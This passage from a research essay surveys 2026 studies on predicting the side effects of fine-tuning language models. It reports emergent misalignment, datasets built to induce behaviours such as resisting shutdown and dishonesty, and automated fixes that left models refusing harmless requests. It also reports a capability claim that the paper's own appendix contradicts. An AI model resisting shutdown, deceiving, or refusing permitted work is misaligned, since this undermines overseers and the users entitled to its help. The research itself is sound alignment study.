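Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in very large ones. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the gain on the task. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that all four of its models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, one of which contained bad medical advice. This included models that had behaved much better than the others before fine-tuning.

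Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in models, data and length of training. The measure also matters, because a single rate of misalignment leaves out some of what the training changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets under one procedure and shows that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

### Forecasts from inside the model

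Researchers found all these effects by training a model and then testing it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to predict them in advance.

Baser and colleagues used the overlap between pairs of facts to predict the side effects of an edit. Before any edit, they recorded the model's internal numbers for both facts at one layer and measured overlap as the cosine of the angle between the two sets of numbers. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's answer about the other changed. Across 1,000 pairs, the rank correlation between overlap and change was 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the model and the editing method. (A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by overlap also ranked them by change.) For an older method based on gradients, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.69.

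This result is impressive for a measurement that takes so little compute, but Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of effect sizes, which makes them easier to rank than pairs chosen at random. The largest model they tested had 8 billion weights. The measurement predicts how much an answer will change, but not what it will change to.

Forgetting also seems to be partly predictable. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on chemistry and tracked 50,000 examples from its earlier training. The model forgot about a quarter as much on examples that were already familiar before that earlier training as on other examples, even those on which it had performed equally well.

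Predicting a change in conduct is harder. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's internal response to a dataset and added this average to its processing of test questions, to imitate the effect of training without doing any. Their datasets looked harmless but shifted the model's preferences. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the item in question:

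| Item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, an advantage a real forecaster wouldn't have.

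### Forecasts from reading the data

Another approach is to have a person or a model read the training data. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets designed to make this difficult. They searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking exchanges that caused some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and favoured those whose effects other models failed to predict. On 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers identified an effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86%, although larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

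The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people may do better on ordinary data. But a 50% score for guessing implies that the forecasters were choosing between options, so the test mostly removes one part of the relevance problem, which is thinking of the right effect. Nobody gave Anthropic a list of possible effects that included dishonesty when it assembled its business-skills data.

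*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a fault such as flattery or deception. It scores forecasters by *AUROC*, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the fault increased than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

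Frontier models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Those models were weaker than the other forecasters, so their low score may not be evidence that predicting oneself is especially hard.

Chen and colleagues did better with a forecaster that combines four numbers:

- how often the fault increased in earlier fine-tunes
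- how often the model already shows the fault
- how consistently the new data encourages the fault
- how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour of any kind

Its AUROC was 0.801 on models and datasets that it had not trained on, and it was right 69.7% of the time on a test where half the answers were yes. It relies mostly on the last of the four numbers it is given. This suggests that it recognises a risky type of dataset, much as a program might estimate the risk of an edit from records of similar edits, and doesn't trace a chain of consequences from the data to the fault. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, its AUROC was 0.785, so most of the improvement came from having the right information.

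This success has limits. Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove risky examples from real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Each dataset also had only about 1,000 examples.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models can be trained to forecast their own behaviour more accurately, but that the training also shifts the behaviour they are learning to predict. One version of Llama shifted so much that its predictions partly described how it behaved before the training. The problem was smaller for Gemma, which barely changed.

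### What automated researchers disturbed

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did the fine-tuning. They tried to correct ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time. They proposed a training method, ran it, looked at the score and tried again. To catch side effects, the system also tested each new model on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and rejected it if any score fell significantly.

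The best methods reduced all ten faults. Anthropic announced that Claude had found these fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these drops counted as significant because, with only 200 test questions, the system rejected a model only if its score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points.

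Any one fall could be chance, but ten out of ten is harder to explain that way. If the fixes had no effect on following instructions, a rise would be about as likely as a fall, and all ten would fall about one time in 1,000. The true probability is higher because the ten cases share test questions and some starting models. I think the fixes probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. According to the appendix, the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

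In two further experiments, agents spent a week correcting ten faults at once in models of 32 and 72 billion weights. Fixing one fault rarely made another significantly worse. The main side effect was that models began refusing harmless requests. This accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in the smaller model and contributed to 84 of 90 in the larger. The researchers had added a test for this because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. They foresaw the type of side effect, but not which methods would cause it.

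The paper describes how strongly a fix carries over to other tests as "hard to foresee before running the experiment". Agents that worked on a single test of resistance to malicious instructions closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one of two related tests and worsened the result on the other.

### Whether the trouble belongs to symbolic programs

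Changing a neural network's weights has side effects that are hard to foresee, so the problem does not come from storing knowledge as sentences and rules. In one respect the problem is worse in networks, because a weight usually affects more than one of the network's behaviors.

Useful changes are easier to find in a network than in a program's code. McCarthy and Hayes complained that no small change to a program's machine code corresponds to learning one new fact, whereas a small change to a network's weights often does. Training also calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the results on the training examples, guidance that AM and EURISKO lacked.

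Damage to a network also tends to be gradual, unlike in EURISKO, where a wrong symbol in the control code could stop the program. A slightly wrong weight usually makes some answers slightly worse, so developers have time to notice the damage and stop the training or go back to a saved copy of the weights.

Developers have continued to improve trained models by changing their weights, although they still forecast the side effects poorly. This is evidence that a system can keep improving without foreseeing the side effects of its changes. It is weaker evidence about a program working alone, because people still choose much of the training data and decide which tests a new model has to pass.
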